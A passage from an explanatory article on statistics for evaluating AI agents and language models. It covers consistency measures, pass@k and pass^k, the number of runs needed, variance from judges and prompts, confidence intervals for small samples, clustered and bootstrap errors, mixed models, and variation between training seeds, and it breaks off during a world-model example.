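Average accuracy doesn't measure whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose a measure of this outcome consistency, which averages (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The measure overstates consistency when there are few runs. With one run it always equals 1, and with five runs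 an agent that succeeds at random half the time scores 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all of them do (pass^k) both follow from the agent's success probability p on a task:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k$$

The evaluator calculates each measure for each task before averaging over tasks, because averaging success rates first would hide how they vary between tasks. An agent that always fixes the same half of the bugs and never fixes the rest scores 50 percent on both measures for any k. An agent that fixes each bug in half of its runs has a pass@5 of 97 percent and a pass^5 of 3 percent.

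In practice p is unknown. If c of m runs succeeded, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass\^{}}k \approx \binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}$$

With seven successes in ten runs, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 8 percent. Raising the observed success rate of 0.7 to the fifth power gives 17 percent, but this method overestimates pass^5 on average because the observed rate is noisy. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the share of sets of k runs that contain only failures. Both estimates need at least k runs.

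DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. If it had that chance of success on every task, its pass@5 would be 88 percent and its pass^5 about 0.5 percent. The measured values were 52.9 and 15.5 percent, so it must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

More recent models still have large gaps between what they can do and what they do every time. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each task. A program checked whether each attempt left the company's records exactly as they should be.

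| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points on an average attempt but by 30 points on tasks completed every time. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89 percent of the tasks at least once. Pass@k is relevant if something can identify a successful attempt, as Lean can for proofs. Pass^k is the better guide when a second attempt can't undo a mistake, such as sending a refund to the wrong customer. It is strict when k is large. An agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time on a task has only an 82 percent chance of succeeding in all of 20 attempts.

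The number of runs needed also depends on the decision they will inform. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that ranking the agents on the flight-delay task would take roughly 39 to 113 runs per agent. A team that only wants a better program needs far fewer. Discarding any program that broke the rules and keeping the best of three attempts raised the median score on hidden flights by 0.0081 over a single attempt. That gain is about three-quarters of the typical standard deviation between identical runs.

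### Sixty thousand attempts at 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason and colleagues, reports 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, from ten runs of all 500 tasks in each of 12 configurations (three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings). A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between its runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

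Setting the temperature to 0 did not consistently reduce the variation, and for one model the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Hardware rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In two runs on the same Django bug, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then planned to "search" for a piece of code in one run and to "check" the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it looked through a whole directory and fixed the bug.

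Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a real improvement. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the improvement, the number of runs for each agent is

$$2\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36, or 36,000 attempts in total for two agents. The number of runs of each agent needed to detect a 1-point gain ranges from 8 to 51 over the observed values of σ.

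But every one of those runs uses the same 500 tasks, so the comparison can only establish which agent is better on them. More runs improve the estimate of what NIST calls benchmark accuracy and do little for generalized accuracy. The published figures for DeepSWE-preview allow a rough calculation. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks implies that W is about 0.11 (500 × 0.015²), and an average of 34.4 percent then leaves about 0.11 for B. The 95 percent margins are:

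| Runs over the 500 tasks | Average on these tasks | Average on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.9 points | ±4.2 points |
| 10 | ±0.9 points | ±3.1 points |
| 36 | ±0.5 points | ±3.0 points |

Going from ten runs to 36 narrows the margin for similar tasks by only a tenth of a point. The margins in the last column are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the 500 tasks were independent random draws, when the tasks come from twelve repositories.

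Repeating a few tasks is useful even when a claim covers only a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and a budget for only 1,100 of the 4,400 runs. If an agent always gets the same result on a given task, one run per task gives the exact average. But the evaluator can't tell from single runs that the results are consistent, and so must report a wide interval in case the unseen runs differ.

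One solution is to run every task once and repeat a random 220 of them, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, the unobserved repeat runs would probably agree too, and the confidence interval can be narrower at the same confidence level. On recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than picking 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent. The confidence guarantee applies to the average over the planned runs, not to new tasks.

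### Prompts and judges as further sources of variation

Instances and runs are often not the only things that vary. If a language model scores the answers, the result also depends on which model judges and how the evaluator words its instructions. *Generalizability theory*, which educational researchers developed for exams with several examiners and questions, extends the two-variance formula to any number of sources. It has two stages:

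1. A pilot, called a G-study, varies every source in combination and estimates how much variance each contributes.
2. A calculation, called a D-study, uses those estimates to predict how precise other designs would be, before anyone pays for them.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates both stages with simulated data, so its numbers illustrate the method and don't measure real models. In the simulation, three language models rate how appropriately 120 learners of English have written a request to a professor. Each model rates each request five times with each of four wordings of the instructions.

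The main result is a coefficient between 0 and 1, the share of variance in the final scores that reflects real differences between the requests. Those differences have a variance of 1.089. Four sources of error can change how the requests rank:

- models disagree about particular requests (0.154);
- prompts do too (0.052);
- some disagreements appear only with a particular pairing of model and prompt (0.072);
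- repeated runs differ (0.108).

With one prompt, one model and one run, the errors add up to 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386), or .74. Using five runs divides only the last error by five, which raises the coefficient to .78. Using two prompts and two models halves the first two errors and quarters the others, which reduces the total to 0.148 and raises the coefficient to .88.

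| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | .87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 |

A researcher who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have missed most of the error. For any one model and prompt, agreement between runs was .91 to .94 on a similar scale, which looks excellent.

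The coefficient also depends on how broad the claim is. If the researcher wants to know only how these three models would rate the requests, disagreements between the models no longer count as error, and the correct coefficient for four prompts, three models and one run rises from .93 to .98.

A small pilot can give poor estimates for the sources of variance it samples least. The simulation had only three models, and the 95 percent interval for the variance in how strictly models rate ran from 0.02 to 4.1. The method also cannot detect an error that all the judges share. The simulated models gave longer requests higher scores than human raters did, and neither the coefficient nor the usual checks of agreement with human raters revealed this bias.

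### What more items can't fix

Measurements on real evaluations also show large errors from sources other than items and runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, calls the sum of the errors from all these sources *total evaluation error*. The usual standard error comes from one judge with one prompt and reflects only the spread of scores between items. In applications to safety and political ideology, it was 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected standard error, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what an evaluator would have reported.

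In the safety application, three judges decided whether 141 answers from four models were safe. Differences between the judges, including disagreements over particular answers and different reactions to the prompts, accounted for 73 percent of the variance in the average. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many judgments. Keeping three judges but using five prompts and eight repeats would require 120 times as many judgments as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5 percent.

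Collecting more data can make the usual interval less reliable. Messing used language models to judge contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. With 100 contests, the usual 95 percent interval contained the average over all the judges and prompts about as often as it should. With 2,000, it did so only 78 percent of the time, because it had narrowed around the result for one judge with one prompt, which differed from that average.

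The best way to spend the budget depends on the evaluation, so Messing recommends a pilot. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions and subjects made up about 80 percent of the variance. The best plan there was to ask new questions until the pool of 200 ran out, then add new prompt wordings. Asking each question three times instead gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large for the same budget.

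Results can also vary with the harness, so an interval based only on repeated runs is a lower bound on the uncertainty. The coding leaderboard Terminal-Bench 2.0 publishes intervals of this kind for its 89 tasks, and they separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing included variation between tasks and between harnesses, no pair remained separate.

Anand asks how far more items can help when the aim is to compare AI systems. Some judges favour particular systems, whatever the question. The error in comparing systems therefore has this form:

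$$\frac{\text{system-by-item variance}}{\text{items}}+\frac{\text{system-by-judge variance}}{\text{judges}}+\frac{\text{remaining variance}}{\text{items}\times\text{judges}}$$

With one judge, adding items does not shrink the middle term, which limits how high the coefficient can go.

Anand estimated these ceilings from 350,000 judgments. When the possible judges were six current models, the ceiling for a single judge was .80 on questions from the benchmark MT-Bench (just under the usual target of .80 before rounding) and between .83 and .93 on three other sets. When Anand added three more judges, one of them deliberately weak, the MT-Bench ceiling fell to .60. A ceiling therefore means little unless the evaluator says which judges it covers. Close to the ceiling, adding questions helps much less than adding a second judge. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges needed 30 questions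 to reach a coefficient of .75, while one judge needed 77 and could not reach .80 with any number of questions.

Changing the judges' task can help more than adding judges. Reaching .80 on 30 MT-Bench questions took 18 judges with a general-purpose scoring guide, but three with the benchmark's own instructions, scale and reference answers. Asking judges to choose the better of two answers raised the ceiling for one judge to .986, although this result came from only 11 systems. It also introduced a bias, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Evaluators who use such comparisons need to run each one in both orders, which doubles the number of judgments.

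## Intervals and tests when instances are few

Most ways of calculating an error bar give nearly the same answer when there are thousands of instances, but with three or ten they can differ by a factor of two or more. The most familiar methods usually give error bars that are too narrow at these small sample sizes.

### One score per instance

The safest analysis averages all the runs on each instance into one score, which avoids pseudoreplication. If every instance has the same number of runs, this doesn't change the overall average. The evaluator plots these scores before calculating anything else.

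When two agents have attempted the same instances, the comparison should use the difference between their scores on each instance. Miller recommends this pairing because hard instances tend to be hard for both agents, so much of the variation cancels. If the two agents' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the average difference.

The plot can show differences between tasks that are lost in the average. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 model configurations on 15 tasks, such as cleaning a public-transport timetable, with five repeats of each. Adding a summary of the input files to the prompt raised the success rate by an average of 10 percentage points (95 percent interval 1 to 19). But the effect varied widely between tasks in results pooled over 11 related configurations.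 The summary added 62 points on a task that involved matching places to the nearest stop. On a task that required a working validation script, it halved the success rate, from 50.9 to 25.5 percent, apparently because a model that knew the column names could describe a validator without running one.

### The price of a small set

Suppose an evaluator has k scores with standard deviation s. If s were the true standard deviation, the 95 percent interval for the average would be the average plus or minus 1.96 s/√k. But s is estimated from the same few scores. Three scores sometimes fall close together by chance, which makes s too small and the interval too narrow. For scores that follow a bell curve, the interval from this formula contains the true average only 81 percent of the time with three instances, and 70 percent with two.

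The *t distribution* corrects for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger multiplier, t, which depends on k. The multiplier is 12.7 for two instances, 4.3 for three and 2.3 for ten. The table gives the distance from the average to either end of the interval, in units of s. Its last column gives the same distance for a different interval, which predicts the score on one new instance.

| Instances | Average, using 1.96 | Average, using t | One new instance |
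|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Going from two instances to three shrinks the interval for the average by almost three-quarters, and each instance added after that shrinks it by less.

### The average and the next instance

A confidence interval for the average doesn't say where the next instance will fall. For that the evaluator needs a *prediction interval*. A new score can differ from the calculated average because instances vary, which contributes a variance of s², and because the average is itself uncertain, which contributes s²/k. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the interval

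$$\text{mean} \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

With more instances, the interval for the average shrinks towards zero width, but the prediction interval for a new instance shrinks only towards plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, because instances vary however precisely the evaluator knows the average.

Suppose a company compares an old and a new harness on ten of its code repositories. The new harness raises the success rate on every one, by 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 15 percentage points. The average gain is 7 points and the standard deviation is 4.4.

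- The 95 percent interval for the average gain is 7 ± 3.1, or 3.9 to 10.1 points.
- The 95 percent prediction interval for an eleventh repository is 7 ± 10.4, or −3.4 to 17.4 points.

The average gain is clearly positive, and the new harness did worse on none of the first ten repositories. But the same calculation gives about an 8 percent chance that it will do worse on the next one, so a company with hundreds of repositories should expect it to do worse on some of them.

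The prediction interval depends heavily on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, and ten scores are too few to check this. A cruder method avoids the assumption by using the range from the lowest score to the highest. If all the repositories are random draws from one population, the next score is equally likely to take any rank among the eleven, so the chance that it falls within the range of the first ten is 9/11, or 82 percent. With k instances the chance is (k − 1)/(k + 1), which is only 50 percent for three instances and reaches 95 percent at 39.

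Run-to-run noise also widens the prediction interval. If each score is an average of m runs, s² estimates B + W/m, so the interval is for the average score over m runs on a new instance. The new instance's true success rate should vary somewhat less than that average.

### Testing the difference

For the ten repositories, an evaluator can also run a *sign-flip test*, which does not assume that the gains follow a bell curve. If the harness made no difference, each gain could just as well have been a loss of the same size. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to put plus and minus signs on the ten numbers, and only two of them give an average at least 7 points from zero. The p-value is therefore 2/1,024, or about 0.002. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a Python library that checks every pattern of signs for up to twelve instances and a random sample of patterns for larger sets.

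When every difference has the same sign, this test gives the same p-value as the sign test, so it too needs at least six instances to reach 0.05. When a few small losses occur among large gains, it can give a lower p-value than the sign test, because it takes the sizes of the differences into account.

Comparing several agents requires more instances. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared significantly different 19 percent of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For six pairs the threshold becomes 0.0083, which the sign-flip test needs at least eight instances to reach.

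### Passes and failures

When each instance gives a single pass or failure, the usual formula for the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from p̂ gives an interval called the *normal approximation*. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve.

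With few instances it can give absurd answers. After three successes out of three, p̂ is 1, the standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. After eight out of ten, the upper end is 105 percent. Three other methods avoid both problems:

- The *Clopper-Pearson* or exact interval keeps every success rate that would give a result at least as high as the observed one, and a result at least as low, with a probability of 2.5 percent or more.
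- The *Wilson* interval keeps every rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, but calculates the standard error from the candidate rate instead of from p̂. The standard error is therefore not zero after a perfect score.
- A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, here a uniform one, and takes the middle 95 percent of the updated probabilities.

| Method | 3 of 3 | 8 of 10 |
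|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 100% to 100% | 55% to 105% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 29% to 100% | 44% to 97% |
| Wilson | 44% to 100% | 49% to 94% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 40% to 99% | 48% to 94% |

The exact lower limit for three successes is 29 percent here, compared with 37 percent under the all-successes rule, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side.

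Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. With three questions, if all true rates are equally likely, half of all results are three successes or three failures. Those results give intervals of zero width, which miss the true rate, so at least half of the intervals miss.

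Wilson and Bayesian intervals performed well in these simulations, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend them. The test favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that it used as its prior, which guarantees the right coverage on average. In further simulations with mismatched priors, its coverage was generally no worse than that of the normal approximation and often better.

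The criticism that Clopper-Pearson intervals are wider than necessary is fair for routine use. But these exact intervals guarantee at least 95 percent coverage at every success rate, while Wilson intervals only come close to 95 percent on average. An agent that succeeds 43 percent of the time will get three out of three in 8 percent of three-instance evaluations, and each time the 95 percent Wilson interval will exclude its true rate. The exact interval is the better choice when an overestimate would have serious consequences, as in a claim that a safeguard works.

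Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran similar simulations for sets of 15 to 100 items and also recommends Wilson for a single success rate. For scores on a scale, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on log-odds, which keeps the interval between 0 and 1. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 items. That cutoff is partly a judgement call, but it's a useful warning that the simulations provide little evidence about the sets of three or five items that evaluators often have.

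Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also require independent results. Fifty pass/fail results from ten tasks run five times each are not independent, so the evaluator has to account for the grouping by task.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller's 2024 paper is the starting point for much of the recent work on error bars in AI evaluation, including the objections from Bowyer and colleagues. One of its main proposals is to use *clustered standard errors*, which social scientists developed for grouped data. Apart from a negligible correction in large samples, the formula is

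$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{\text{clusters}}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{scores in cluster}}(\text{score}-\text{mean})\Bigr)^2}$$

The evaluator subtracts the overall mean from every score, adds up the differences within each cluster and squares each total. If scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their differences add up and the standard error grows, whereas the differences mostly cancel if the scores are unrelated.

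Correcting for clustering can make the standard error much larger. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller analysed results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

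This works well with 588 clusters but badly with three. For three clusters of equal size, the formula gives a standard error 18 percent smaller than the one calculated from the three cluster averages. If an evaluator then multiplies the smaller standard error by 1.96 instead of 4.3, the t interval is 2.7 times as wide as the resulting interval.

The problem remains at moderate numbers of clusters. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5 percent have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent. They cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters from the econometric literature.

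### The cluster bootstrap

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. For grouped data, the evaluator draws whole clusters at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. The new sample has as many clusters as the original and keeps all the runs in each. The evaluator calculates its average, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the averages as the interval.

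García-Carrasco and colleagues applied the cluster bootstrap to their fifteen tasks, drawing 10,000 resamples and keeping all five repeats of each chosen task. They report that the resulting intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals that treat the 75 attempts per model as independent. The difference was larger for Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion parameters, a small model that passed 58 of 75 attempts, or 77 percent. Its Wilson interval over attempts runs from 67 to 85 percent, while its cluster bootstrap interval runs from 57 to 93 percent.

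The bootstrap can only resample the instances in the sample. With three instances, one resample in 27 contains only the lowest-scoring instance, and one in 27 contains only the highest-scoring one. Each share is more than 2.5 percent, so the 95 percent interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are spread symmetrically around the true average, this interval contains the true average 75 percent of the time.

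Even with fifteen tasks, a bootstrap interval can be too narrow when the score is near 100 percent. The best model in the study passed 74 of 75 attempts, and its bootstrap interval was 96 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval over attempts was wider, at 93 to 99.8 percent, although the bootstrap was supposed to be the more cautious method. The model had perfect scores on fourteen tasks and passed four of five attempts on the other, so no resample could contain a task on which it usually fails. Treating each task as a single trial gives a more cautious interval. The model passed all five repeats on 14 of 15 tasks, and the Wilson interval for the share of such tasks is 70 to 99 percent.

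García-Carrasco and colleagues call their intervals approximate and treat them as descriptions of their own set of tasks. They checked their regression results with the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom (one less than the number of tasks), and every effect that had differed significantly from zero still did. Arawjo is stricter and advises against ordinary bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. In Arawjo's simulations, these intervals were too narrow in almost every setting.

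Clusters of very different sizes add another difficulty. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, notes that the number of observations then varies between resamples, because the largest clusters may appear several times or not at all. If an evaluator resampled the twelve repositories in SWE-bench Verified, about 35 percent of the resamples would contain no bugs from Django, the largest repository.

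### Mixed and hierarchical models

A *mixed model* describes how the grouped results might have arisen and estimates all its parts together. For an agent with several runs on each task, the steps are:

1. Assume that every run on task j succeeds with the same probability, p_j.
2. Convert each p_j to log-odds, ln(p_j/(1 − p_j)), which can take any value from minus to plus infinity.
3. Assume that the tasks' log-odds are random draws from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ.
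4. Estimate μ, τ and every p_j from all the results at once.

A *hierarchical Bayesian model* can have the same structure, but the evaluator also states a prior for μ and τ before seeing the results.

These models share information between tasks. An evaluator who calculates each task's success rate separately uses *no pooling*, and one who treats all runs as if they came from a single task uses *complete pooling*. Mixed models use *partial pooling*, which moves each task's estimate part of the way towards the overall average. In terms of the variances B and W, the weight on the task's own result is roughly

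$$\frac{B}{B+W/m}$$

Suppose an agent averages 60 percent, B is 0.09 and W is 0.15, and the agent succeeds in all five runs on one task. The weight is 0.75, so the estimated success rate on that task is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 60, or 90 percent. After a single successful run, the weight would be 0.375 and the estimate 75 percent. Partial pooling is most useful when some tasks have many more runs than others, as Pilditch notes, because estimates for tasks with little data depend most on results from the other tasks.

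Partial pooling assumes that the tasks are comparable draws from one population, with no known reason to expect one to differ from another, and that the agent's log-odds of success on them roughly follow a bell curve. If four tasks are routine repairs and the fifth is a large redesign, partial pooling will make the agent look better at redesigns than it is.

The weight also depends on B, which an evaluator can estimate only very roughly from a few tasks. If B were 0.03 in the example instead of 0.09, and W were higher by the same amount, the estimate after five successes would fall from 90 to 77 percent.

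### Why the prior matters

If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation with three instances runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The upper end falls to 3.7 times the observed value with four instances and 1.8 times with ten. More runs on the same instances would not narrow the interval much.

Standard software can hide the problem by estimating the between-instance variance as exactly zero, a result statisticians call a *singular fit*. Mandujano Reyes encountered this with simulated yes-or-no scores. The model reduced to an ordinary one without warning and showed no clustering, although the simulated data contained some. An evaluator who does not notice will treat every run as independent.

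Disciplines disagree about how many groups a mixed model needs. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, list rules of thumb of five to eight groups in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They simulated plant measurements on two to eight mountains to test how reliably different models detect an effect of temperature on height. They recommend starting with a mixed model regardless of the number of groups, and switching to *fixed effects*, which estimate each group separately, if the fit is singular.

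This is sensible advice for estimating an effect across the groups in the data, but *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that fixed effects allow no predictions for other groups. An evaluator who switches to fixed effects because there are only three tasks can no longer use the model to make a claim about a fourth.

A Bayesian prior keeps the estimate of τ away from zero and can rule out implausibly large values. With three instances, it may also determine much of the result. If three scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the t interval for their average is plus or minus 25 points. If the true standard deviation were already known to be 10, the interval would be only plus or minus 11 points. A prior can narrow the interval by supplying information about the standard deviation, but the narrower interval is only as reliable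 as the evidence for the prior.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. The simple average over all questions is 78 percent because most were about reasoning, whereas the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains.

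Their prior for τ, the spread between domains, is surprisingly tight, with a 95 percent probability that τ is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. For an agent that averages 50 percent, a τ of 0.2 would put nearly all domains between 40 and 60 percent. The two domains were 1.8 apart on that scale. Each had thousands of questions, so the data outweighed the prior and the estimates stayed close to the raw results. The same prior would have pulled the estimates almost together with only ten questions per domain.

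*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of AI-written explanations, used a much wider prior for τ, the spread between test items. The prior's 95 percent limit is about 8, or 40 times as high. At a τ of 8, an agent would almost always succeed on some items and almost always fail on others.

Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to simulate results from the prior before using it and check that they look plausible. With few instances, it also makes sense to fit the model with a tight and a loose prior and report both results. If the conclusion changes, the instances do not provide enough evidence to settle the question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) made a similar comparison by fitting models with and without partial pooling across its five laboratory tasks.

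Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two models as equivalent when one's interval lies inside the other's. This is risky in small evaluations, where intervals can be so wide that one contains the other even when the models really differ by a lot. Computing an interval for the difference between the models is safer.

### NIST's comparison on 22 models

Keller and colleagues analysed 22 AI models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models and simpler methods gave similar accuracy estimates and differed mainly in their error bars. In NIST's GPQA-Diamond example, the intervals for generalized accuracy were widest with simple averages, narrower with several runs per question and narrowest with the mixed model.

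The mixed model also estimated how difficult each question was. Chemistry questions were the hardest for these models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the models' results. An evaluator can use these estimates to find faulty questions or wrong labels, which an overall average would not reveal.

These are good reasons to use a mixed model on an established benchmark, where there are enough questions to check at least some of its assumptions. They don't apply when there are only three or four instances. Arawjo reports that Keller and colleagues themselves consider any frequentist method, which includes the standard mixed model, to be of limited use on very small benchmarks.

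### When a table is better

Suppose an agent has attempted three tasks ten times each. The intervals in this table are Wilson intervals for its reliability on each task.

| Task | Successes | Success rate on this task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a date format | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| Add a missing test | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| Restructure a database | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% |

The average success rate is 70 percent. Pooling all 30 runs gives a Wilson interval of 52 to 83 percent, which overstates the precision because it ignores the grouping of runs by task. A t interval computed from the three task averages covers every possible rate from 0 to 100 percent. A hierarchical model would give an interval between these two in width, depending on the prior.

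The table is more useful than any of these intervals because it shows that the agent did well on two small changes and badly on a large one. The average therefore depends mostly on which tasks the evaluator happened to include.

With fewer than about five instances, a table of every result is usually the best main report, with a t interval if the instances were drawn at random. A table is also better than a model when the evaluator chose the instances to be as different as possible, because a normal distribution doesn't describe a set chosen that way. The individual scores are also more informative than a mixed model's estimate if the model returns a variance of zero or its conclusion changes from one reasonable prior to another.

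## Repeating a finding across trained models and model sizes

A table with one row per instance is as useful for trained models as for tasks. When an evaluator tests whether a training method makes models harmful, each trained model is one instance, so 10,000 answers from a single model fill only one row.

Suppose 30 percent of one model's 10,000 answers are harmful. The 95 percent margin of error for that model is less than one percentage point. But if the true rate varies between training seeds with a standard deviation of 8 points, a second model trained in exactly the same way could easily have a rate of 20 or 40 percent. Counting the 10,000 answers as separate evidence about the training method would be pseudoreplication, because they all come from one trained model.

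Variation between training seeds can be larger than the effects researchers are studying. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared training data and recipes. They then retrained one version three times, changing only the seed, and the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent on 1,000 Greek problems. This 7.7-point spread exceeded every difference they had measured between datasets and recipes. They calculate that confirming the largest of those differences, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version.

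The same three models all reasoned in Greek, which the original model never did. One finding from a training run can therefore be stable across seeds while another is mostly noise, so the evaluator has to check each finding separately. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which trained language models on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary text, found the same contrast. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the average gain on standard tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

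### What each kind of repeat tests

| What the evaluator changes | What the repeat tests |
|---|---|
| Only the sampled answers | How precisely the result is known for this one model |
| The training seed | Whether the result depends on random starting values or the order of the examples |
| The base model, within one family | Whether it depends on one base model's size, version or original training |
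| The model family | Whether it depends on one developer's architecture, data and methods |
| The training data | Whether it depends on a peculiarity of one dataset |

Repeats at one level, such as the fine-tuning seed, can't replace repeats at another, such as the base model. A new fine-tuning seed changes the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, but the base model stays the same. Ten models fine-tuned from it with different seeds would all inherit any peculiarity it has. Fine-tuning ten base models once each can't separate variation between base models from variation between seeds, just as running each task once can't separate variation between tasks from variation between runs.

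### A 39-point advantage on one checkpoint

A *world model* predicts how an environment will change after an action, so that a planner can test a sequence of actions before taking any. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) reproduced one such model, LeWorldModel, on TwoRoom, a simple environment in which a dot moves between two rooms joined by a door. Critics of such models had predicted that planners would do badly when the dot first has to move away from its goal, as it often does to go through the door.

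Singh tested this with 110 pairs of episodes. In each pair, one goal was in the dot's own room and the other was in the next room, at almost the same distance. Before running any episodes, Singh published the design, the list of episodes and the rule for interpreting each outcome. A program with access to the dot's true position reached every goal, so none was impossible. The planner reached 79.1 percent of the goals in the same room and 40.0 percent of those in the next room, a difference of 39.1 percentage points (p = 3.4 × 10⁻⁸).

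Singh then repeated the test in two other ways:

| Model and set-up | Advantage for same-room goals | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint, as planned | +39.1 points | +27.2 to +51.0 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Same checkpoint, action scaling corrected | +12.7 points | +0.5 to +24.9 | 0.054 |
| Another checkpoint | −6.4 points | −16.4 to +3.7 | 0.248 |

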